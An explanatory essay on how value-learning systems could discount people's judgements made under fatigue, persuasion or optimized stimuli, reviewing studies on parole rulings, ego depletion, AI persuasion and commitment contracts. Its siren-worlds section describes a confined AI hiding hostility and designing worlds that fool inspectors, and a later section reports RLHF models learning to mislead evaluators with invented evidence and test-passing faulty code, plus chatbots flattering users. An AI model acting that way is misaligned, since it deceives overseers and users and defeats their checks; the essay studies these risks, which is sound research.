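# Representing self-distrust in value learning: how an AI can discount judgements made under manipulation, fatigue or optimized stimuli

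## What does it mean to distrust your own judgement, and why must a value learner know?

Value learning is the branch of AI research concerned with systems that infer what a person wants from their choices, ratings, corrections or statements, and then act on it. Researchers study it because nobody knows how to write human goals down directly. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave the example of a very capable machine told to rid a human body of cancer cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, and if the machine's makers forbid one harmful method, it uses the closest one they failed to forbid. Soares proposed that a system might instead learn which outcomes people value from labelled examples, just as systems learn to recognise cats in videos even though engineers cannot write a rule for doing so. *Learning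 the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Soares's name for the whole challenge.

The most widespread technique of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and a program uses their answers to fit a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much people want it. The chatbot then trains to score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most work in the field assumes that feedback is directly related to the reward function. But people think the judgements they make when exhausted, under pressure, or facing something built to win them over should count for little. A *judgement* here is any single choice, rating or stated preference that the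 learner uses as evidence.

A personal finance assistant, for example, has a record of both what people say they want and what they buy, and the two can disagree. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that reads a user's balances and transactions from linked accounts and stores stated goals, such as saving for a car, as "financial memories". Business Today's *Claude can now check your bank transactions and spot unusual charges* describes a similar feature from Anthropic, with access to up to two years of transactions.

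An assistant is learning whether Ana, a hypothetical user, would rather save or spend. Of the 6 judgements she gave when rested, 5 favour saving. Of the 14 she gave after midnight, only 3 do. Ana has said that her late-night choices should count for less. If the assistant weighs all 20 judgements equally, it will conclude that she prefers to spend, because only 8 favour saving. If it acts on her remark, its conclusion may change, and how much depends on the form in which it stores the remark.

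### The standard model of choice

A learner needs some account of how choices relate to values, since people do not always pick what they value most. The usual one has a long history in psychology and economics, and goes by the names of Boltzmann, Bradley–Terry and logit. For two options A and B it reads:

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the person's reward function. The logistic function turns the difference in value between two options into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. The number β, called the rationality coefficient, sets how closely choices follow values. With a high β the person nearly always takes the option they value more, even when the margin is small, and with a low β they take it only slightly more often than the other. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose either option.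 If two options lie one unit apart in value, then under this model the person chooses the better one about 99 times in 100 at β = 5, 73 times at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 0.2.

Kaufmann and colleagues explain the formula as noisy perception. The person sees each option's value with random noise added and picks whichever looks best at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this yields the formula exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula differently. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann model is the one that adds no further assumptions, and β falls as the shortfall grows.

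The system learns by running the formula backwards, from an observed choice to the reward functions that would have made it likely. A choice with a high β is strong evidence against some reward functions, while a choice with β at zero was equally likely whatever the person wants, so it carries no information. β can therefore serve as a *reliability weight*, the number for how strongly a judgement counts as evidence. The common version of the model sets it to 1 for everyone on every occasion. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful, because the learner then treats careless choices as careful ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference will need richer models of human limits than this one.

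### Self-distrust and what it is not

*Self-distrust* is a person's view that their own judgements in certain conditions deserve less weight, or none. *Conditions* are the circumstances of a judgement, such as the time of day, the person's state, who was asking them and what they were shown.

Philosophers have studied the same kind of self-doubt about beliefs. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she becomes somewhat less confident and rechecks her work, although nothing about the patient has changed. Doubting one's judgement at another time is easier to make sense of than doubting it now. Under a principle called Reflection, someone who knows how strongly they will later believe a claim should believe it that strongly now. Ulysses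 has good reason to violate this principle, because he expects the Sirens to entrance him. Doubting a judgement while making it is stranger, because one has to use one's judgement to discount it. If Ana makes her remark when rested, she is doubting her judgement at another time, as Ulysses does.

Self-distrust is most often confused with random error. Random errors fall on both sides, so they average out as data accumulates. Ana's late choices lean towards spending, and another hundred like them would only make the assistant more confident that she prefers to spend. Lowering β for every choice does not help either, because in the simplest case it stretches the scale of the learned values without changing their order.

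In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on comparisons in which three out of four labels favoured an answer containing a known cognitive bias. With β fixed at any of the four levels they tried, the models answered correctly about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two test sets. When β varied between comparisons and fell wherever bias was likely, they answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The researchers simulated the biased labels, so the result is evidence of what varying β can do, but provides little evidence of how often real raters go wrong.

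Self-distrust also differs from inconsistency, which a learner can find in the record without asking anyone. Kaufmann and colleagues report, for instance, that the preferences people express in ratings disagree significantly with those they express in rankings. The disagreement alone doesn't show which set to believe, whereas a person who distrusts some of their own judgements can say which ones to discount. People can also distrust judgements that are perfectly consistent. Someone who orders a drink at eleven every night may still want those orders ignored.

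A real change of mind leaves the old judgements out of date without making them bad. If Ana took a better-paid job and decided to enjoy her money, her earlier votes for saving would no longer apply, though nothing was wrong with them when she gave them. A change of mind happens at a particular time, whereas distrust applies whenever a certain condition holds, which in Ana's case is every night. Any method that judges the past from a later standpoint risks confusing the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, at a chosen end point, still supports the way things went. A score of this kind does not distinguish between a person who rejects a past choice because they have changed since and one who never trusted it.

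The remaining option is to rely on other people's opinions. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, a language model estimated which labels reflected bias, and the raters had no say in it. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". We can prove to them with probability theory that this is impossible, but we have no such proof that Ana ought to save. Horter and colleagues concede that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism.

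An outsider can prompt self-distrust, as the person who counted the doctor's waking hours did. But the doubt becomes the doctor's own only when she accepts it, and sometimes she doesn't have to. If a known practical joker tells her with a smirk that she has swallowed a hallucinogen, she can carry on as before. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, also tries to use the person's own verdict as the standard. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" and warns against paternalism, though the AI often has to guess what the person's verdict would be.

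### What the learner has to store

Ana's remark is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. To use it, an assistant has to store it as a condition, a verdict and a scope.

The condition is "late at night". That could mean after midnight or more than sixteen hours since she woke, and when she works a night shift, one can be true without the other. A clock time is easy to check. "When I'm not myself" may be closer to what she means, but no device can measure it.

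Her verdict is "less", which gives a direction and no number. It might mean half the usual weight or almost none.

People tend not to say how widely their self-distrust applies. Ana was presumably thinking of purchases. If the assistant applies her remark to everything, it will also discount the film she picks at one in the morning, which she has no complaint about. If it applies the remark only to future purchases, it will still give full weight to the 14 late judgements already on file. It must also determine whether the remark covers what she says about it at night, such as an instruction to forget it.

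Once these are in place, the assistant can attach a *flag*, an explicit mark that a condition makes judgements suspect, and a *weighting rule* can give each condition a reliability weight.

### Siren worlds

Ana's tiredness at midnight is a mild case because, unlike a shop's offer, it was not designed to make her spend. An *optimized stimulus* is anything that a person, an AI or a search process has selected or designed to obtain a favourable judgement. Many are harmless, such as a clear explanation that an editor has polished. The influence becomes *manipulation* when it works by means that the person judging would reject if they saw them plainly.

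In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took the idea to its extreme in a thought experiment. A superintelligent AI hides its hostility from its makers, who have confined it so well that it can only design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a world, its plan is carried out.

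The inspectors judge a world by what Armstrong calls their inspection criteria, which include their values, how they would look around a world and follow up a first impression, their summary statistics, and every clever scheme for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are still much simpler than a whole future universe, so they miss a great deal of it. The AI designs a *siren world*, which passes inspection but is packed with suffering where the criteria do not reach.

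Armstrong could imagine falling for a world that looks complicated, wrong and scary at first, but hints at something intriguing. Following the hint, he would find that he understood the world better, and then his own values. Each doubt would resolve into a new confirmation, so he would feel that he was growing wiser.

Armstrong then removes the AI from the example. If a hostile designer could build such a world, it is already among the possible worlds, and a search for the world that best meets the criteria could find it without anyone intending harm. On an optimistic view, good worlds should far outnumber siren worlds, because being happy is easier than faking happiness on top of hidden misery, which takes extra machinery to conceal. Even if that is right, Armstrong points to a second danger, the *marketing world*, which is whatever world scores highest at *seeming* good. It needs no designer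 and no concealed evil. Really good worlds are unlikely to score highest, since other things make them good. For example, people in a marketing world might declare their happiness all day in case an observer is listening, which happy people don't normally do.

Adding more checks does not solve the problem, because the inspection criteria already include the whole procedure. If the inspectors apply a summary score, then an automated audit, and then look for themselves, the search favours worlds that pass the score, pass the audit and appeal to the inspectors. A different procedure would select a different world, but that would also be a marketing world. Armstrong treats this as a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His remedy is to limit the search.

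A reader of the post objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong answered that the same problem arises when an AI simulates the consequences of a decision and a person glances at them before approving or refusing. The reader also suggested that this was only overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits the noise in its data. Armstrong agreed that the two are close, but said that the search here fits the wrong target, people's approval, instead of a good choice. More data helps against noise but doesn't correct a wrong target, and Ana's late-night lean differs from random error in the same way.

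The argument doesn't include an estimate of how much optimization a search must apply before marketing worlds dominate its results, and nobody has observed one. But similar failures have occurred on a small scale. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which an agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the camera angle available to its human raters. Nobody had intended to fool the raters, but the training rewarded their approval, which depended on the camera angle.

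A value learner urgently needs to account for self-distrust because, in the standard model, it infers a larger gap in value the more consistently people favour an option. Optimizing for approval can produce that consistency whatever the option is worth. A learner that uses one β for every judgement will then draw its firmest conclusions from judgements that a person or a search process engineered. The person judging may not object, because in Armstrong's example the stimulus works by settling their doubts. So how certain a judgement feels is a poor guide to how far to trust it.

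The warning has to come instead from the condition, which is who or what selected the thing on display, from how many candidates, and with what aim. A person can set a flag for this in advance, as Ulysses gave his orders before his ship came within earshot of the Sirens. The flag need not imply that what the person approved is bad. A world that charms every inspector may well be excellent, but when β is zero, their approval is no evidence that it is. This condition is much harder to observe than Ana's. Her assistant can check a clock, but an offer that beat ten thousand others in testing looks like any other offer on the screen, and the company that ran the tests may hold the records.

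## How far do fatigue, persuasion and optimized stimuli move people's judgements?

How much an AI should discount a judgement depends on how far fatigue, persuasion or an optimized stimulus moved it, and in which direction. Researchers measure this shift by comparing people's judgements with and without the condition. They often report it as *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

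### Fatigue

The most famous evidence on fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each working day into three sessions. Prisoners' success rate was about 65% at the start of a session, fell nearly to zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that judges grow tired of deciding and fall back on refusing parole, which leaves things as they are.

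If so, tiredness pushes judgements in one direction. But the cases were not in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole at any hour. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. However, Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

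Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce the same pattern by avoiding long cases just before a break. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2. Nearly any case fits when 15 minutes are left, but with 5 minutes left, Glöckner calculated that 46% of the unfavourable cases still fit and only 12% of the favourable ones. Favourable cases make up 36% of the total, so they would make up only about 13% of those that fit. The long cases wait until after the break, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session. When Glöckner simulated such a judge with cases in random order, the success rate fell about as steeply as in the real data.

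The simulated judge has to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that the boards did not know the details of a case in advance. But Glöckner obtained a decline even without any foresight, after copying two features of the original data. Successive rulings resembled each other slightly, and the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The case that runs over the time limit is more often a long one, and long cases more often end favourably, so this omission removes favourable rulings from the end.

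Judges may still tire, but we can't work out by how much from these data. The size of the drop is also a reason for doubt, since a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could have such a large effect, and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. Legal writers often cite it as a reason to bring AI into the courts, and in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou warns them against doing so.

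Danziger and colleagues had in mind an explanation based on *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Psychologists test this theory by giving some participants a task that demands self-control and others an easier version, then comparing how well the two groups do on a second task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their meta-analysis of published experiments put the effect at d = 0.62. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimate dropped to nearly zero.

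Hagger and Chatzisarantis later organised a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants. It found an effect size of d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also failed to find the effect in data from Many Labs 3, a separate multi-laboratory project.

Defenders of ego-depletion theory doubt that the replications tired anyone. In the original version of the task, participants got used to crossing out every letter *e* in a text, and then had to resist the habit when the rules changed. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the 23 laboratories used the complicated rules but skipped the stage that built the habit. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that a later multi-site test had not settled the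 matter either. The replications give good reason to doubt that brief mental effort changes judgement much, but they provide little evidence about a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours, because a short laboratory task is a poor substitute for a night without sleep.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of the kind of labelling that value learners rely on. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among the students fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh. The average run of tweets given the same label also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign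 that the students were labelling with little thought.

Fatigue may not fully explain this. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but neither their speed nor the tweet's length predicted agreement. The best predictor was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases. In the later batches, tests and deadlines probably led the students to spread their work over more days.

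The students might also have reached agreement of 98 by sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. The study had three raters and didn't measure tiredness directly, so it can't separate fatigue from boredom or from standards that drifted apart. We also can't tell from a fall in agreement whether the late labels shifted in a consistent direction.

### Raters who contradict themselves

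People can also give unreliable judgements when nothing suggests that they are tired. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words. In about one in six of 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

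Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. They split the raters in half by consistency, and the more consistent half judged the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. In a simulation of five-rater majority votes, removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of requests. The appendix counts 17 flips when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent raters do, so the 18.6% may combine the two.

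The study shows instability but doesn't test whether fatigue causes it, because Ghafouri and colleagues compared consistent raters with inconsistent ones, not tired raters with rested ones. Their main explanation for the scores on "Hello" is that the rater had no opinion about the reply and gave a number because the task required one. A rested rater can do the same in the morning, and a flag for late hours would miss it. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent.

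Their measure counts raters as inconsistent if they see large differences between requests on the same theme, even if they would give every request the same score again next week. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore be honest disagreement about what is harmful. A developer who deletes the inconsistent raters makes the system stricter, and may also remove some of that disagreement along with the noise.

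### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

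The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, the AI moved people 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The conversations also changed behaviour when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

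The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

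Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A field experiment suggests that AI persuasion has much less influence when it is covert and occurs during everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, a second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the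 one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not appeared outside them.

This is less reassuring for value learning, because a system that asks someone for a judgement already has their attention on the topic, as in the open conversations, and records the judgement immediately, when the effect is strongest. If a finance assistant argues for an investment and then asks Ana whether she wants it, her enthusiasm may have faded by spring, but the system will still give her recorded "yes" full weight.

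### Being persuaded and being manipulated

A large change of opinion does not show that anything went wrong. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. If Ana changes her mind because the assistant shows her that her savings are losing value to inflation, her new judgement deserves more weight than the old one.

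One way to tell the two apart is to tell people about the influence and see whether it still works. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the standard version. When they told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned argument, the effect was much smaller. The participants had apparently responded to the evidence, and knowing the AI's aim gave them no reason to disown the result.

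*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in an experiment with 24 people. A chatbot secretly adapted its replies to participants' heart rate and pupil size, and they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive than a version that did not adapt. Once they knew about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is what one would expect if people reject the method when they see it plainly. But the disclosure always came in the second half, so participants may have lost interest by then. They also rated how persuasive the chatbot seemed, which is not the same as changing their minds.

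A single conversation can also both inform and mislead. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could inspect the AI's reasons, but some of those reasons were false, and participants rarely noticed. Someone persuaded by an invented statistic would presumably object on finding out. A flag for "I had just talked to a persuasive AI" is too broad, because it would also discard judgements that people made with better information than before. A useful flag would need to record how the AI persuaded them and whether its claims were true.

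### Optimized stimuli

Some of the earliest direct evidence that optimized stimuli can move people's judgements came from computer vision. Researchers could already make an image-recognition program name the wrong object by searching for very slight changes to an image that would mislead it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes shifted their answers too.

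Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited time to compare two altered copies of the same picture, so a lack of time to look can't explain the result. People were asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat, although neither contained one. More often than chance would predict, they chose the copy that had been optimized for a machine to classify as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. The effect was small, and participants had nothing at stake in their answers. Still, changes optimized to influence a machine also shifted people's judgements, and were so hard to see that people could hardly have flagged them.

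*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) comes closer to the problem that worries value-learning researchers. Wen and colleagues trained language models with standard RLHF, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long text, or a program it had written, was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

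The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. This is a small version of Armstrong's marketing worlds. The time limit matters because people with an hour to check might have caught more of the errors, but paid raters are often short of time too.

Later experiments optimized chatbots directly for persuasion and tested them on far more people. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, from the London School of Economics, describes research in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models. Chatbots trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than those without such training. The most persuasive arguments contained many facts, but the more facts the chatbots included, the less accurate they tended to be. Wen's models had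 also become more convincing without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

Ordinary ratings may contain a milder form of the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which answers were more likely to be preferred if they matched a user's views. Training a system on such ratings rewards it for flattering people, whether or not its developers want that.

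### Noise or a push in one direction

The direction of the errors matters a great deal. Suppose that 55% of people's careful judgements favour option A over option B. If fatigue turns one judgement in five into a coin toss, A still gets 54% of the votes, and a learner with enough data will correctly infer that people prefer A. If a persuader instead shifts one judgement in five to B, whatever the person would otherwise have chosen, A gets 44%, and the learner will wrongly infer that people prefer B.

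Of the three conditions, persuasion has the strongest evidence that it moves people's judgements. Separate teams have found large immediate effects in randomized experiments with thousands of people. Persuasion moves judgements in whatever direction the persuader chooses, although some of the effect comes from good reasons.

The evidence for optimized stimuli is thinner. Experiments have shown that optimized images, answers to questions, computer programs and political arguments can shift people's judgements, but each experiment used a different kind of search and a different measure. They give no general rule for how much optimization makes a judgement worthless. Judgements shift towards whatever the search rewarded, and when that is human approval, the errors favour the system being evaluated.

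Fatigue has the weakest case of the three, because the parole study is too hard to interpret, the effect of brief mental effort is close to zero in the largest replications, and the annotation study had only three raters. Fatigue most plausibly adds noise to judgements. The longer runs of identical labels are a partial exception, because clustered errors take more data to average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that rater strain could also bias judgements in one direction if it persists or if many raters work under the same bad conditions.

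The research therefore gives little support to a rule that discounts everyone's late-night judgements. Ana's flag doesn't depend on such a rule, because some people may change a great deal when they are tired even if the average effect is near zero, and in her own record, the judgements she makes after midnight lean towards spending.

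## Do people know when their judgement is failing, and can they say so in advance?

Ana's flag depends on her own account of herself, so it is only as reliable as her self-knowledge. She might predict at breakfast that she will judge badly at midnight, notice it when it happens, or regret a purchase the next day. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these abilities.

### Noticing at the time

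Some of the clearest evidence comes from sleep experiments. In one, researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. Those who had four or six hours got steadily worse on every cognitive task, until they performed about as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first but then hardly changed, and did not clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups.

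Other laboratories have mostly seen the same levelling off in felt sleepiness. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* reports that young men's average sleepiness, on a nine-point scale, rose from 3.22 to 4.66 after four nights of short sleep, but only to 4.73 after seven. The increase was significant in the morning ratings but not in the evening ones. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* mentions an exception, an experiment by Lo and colleagues in which felt sleepiness kept rising strongly from the second night.

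A flag that applies "when I feel tired" would therefore miss much of the decline. Hours awake are a better guide, since lapses of attention in the two-week experiment rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 16 hours a day. If Ana's assistant knew when she got up each morning, it might estimate her alertness better than she could. But these experiments measured attention and thinking, not preferences, and an inattentive person may still want the same things.

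Many biases, unlike tiredness, produce no feeling. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. Of these, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 admitted any bias, while 63% said that their ratings were accurate and 13% that they had been too modest. Some of the 79 were presumably right, but it is unlikely that 87% of the 91 students were better than average. When other researchers repeated the test with 621 Americans, 18% admitted bias.

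People see some of their failings more clearly than their biases. In one of their surveys, Pronin and colleagues found that students thought themselves less prone than their classmates to eight biases, but no less prone to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. They explain this by saying that people find out about these failings, either as they happen or when the deadline passes. In the later replications, people did rate themselves less prone to these failings too, but the gap was only about a third as large as for biases.

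Like procrastination, Ana's late-night spending leaves evidence she can see later, because it appears on her bank statement. If a chatbot's flattery sways her, she has no such record, so she is unlikely to set a flag for it.

### Predicting it

Someone can know they have a weakness and still underestimate how strong it will be next time. Economists have measured this for *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. In Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages over seven weeks. They chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when they had to start immediately than when the work was for a later date.

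Augenblick and Rabin summarise this with a factor of 0.83, by which people multiply the value of everything that is not immediate. Someone with no present bias would have a factor of 1, so the bias is the shortfall of 0.17. The participants also predicted what they would choose when the time came. Their predictions implied that they foresaw at most 24% of the shortfall, or about 0.04, so they expected to behave like people with a factor of 0.96 or higher.

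If people misjudge to the same degree when they flag their own judgements, they will ask for discounts that are much too small. Someone whose late-night judgements deserved 40% less weight would request a reduction of about 10%. Nobody has tested this, and people may find it easier to flag tiredness than to forecast their own laziness. Still, the possibility is a reason to trust Ana more about which judgements to discount than about how much to discount them.

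People seem to be better at predicting others than themselves. In a classroom survey, students had to email their instructor before a deadline. On average, they predicted that they would do so 22 days early and their classmates 9 days early. They actually did it 7 days early. Ana might answer more accurately if her assistant asked how much people similar to her change after midnight.

People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted 4 to 12% fewer tasks when they chose just after finishing a batch of work instead of just before. Recent effort pushed their choices in one direction, so fatigue does not always act as noise. The effort also affected their plans for later dates, when they would no longer be tired. Ana may therefore set a different rule at one in the morning than she would at breakfast.

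### Offers of restraint

A researcher can see whether people accept restraints on their future behaviour instead of asking them to describe their weaknesses. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 on condition that they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer, a form of *commitment contract*, can never pay more than the other, so someone who picks it appears to distrust their future self and want a push. Forty-nine percent of members picked it, compared with 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

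Carrera and colleagues then offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only to members who came fewer than 12 times. About a third of members took it. Roughly half of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose the one for fewer, although nobody who wants to control their future behaviour has a reason to choose both.

The members had not simply misread the offers, since those who expected to make many visits thought they would probably succeed under the first contract and fail under the second. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what a contract is worth to them or feel some social pressure to accept.

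To help some members know themselves better, the researchers showed them their own past attendance and told them that members of this gym tend to overestimate how often they will come. By the researchers' estimate, these members then recognised 49% of their present bias, up from 30%. But they became 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract for more visits. This makes sense, because a member who expects to skip the gym also expects to lose the $80. Of those who took up such a contract, 35% missed the target.

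*When Commitment Fails* describes a similar result among people on low incomes, who designed their own savings plans and chose their own penalties for missing a payment. Of these people, 55% defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that they foresaw only part of the problem and so chose penalties too weak to keep them to the plan.

If an assistant offers to discount Ana's late-night judgements and she taps "yes", she may only be agreeing with a suggestion that sounds sensible. The assistant can easily check this with Carrera's method, by asking her on another occasion whether to discount her morning judgements. If she agrees to that as well, neither answer is good evidence of self-distrust. With a flag, unlike a gym contract, Ana loses no money when she slips, so knowing her own weakness gives her no reason to refuse.

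### Regretting it afterwards

Regret requires no foresight, so a learner could treat it as a late sign that a judgement was unreliable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the largest body of evidence on when chatbot users express regret. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations. In a test, more than 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

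The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300.

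Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A value learner uses ratings like these as evidence, but here they were more favourable where the user's judgement was more open to doubt.

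But in conversations with signs that a distortion had actually occurred, ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their own values or made value judgements that weren't really theirs. Some had sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

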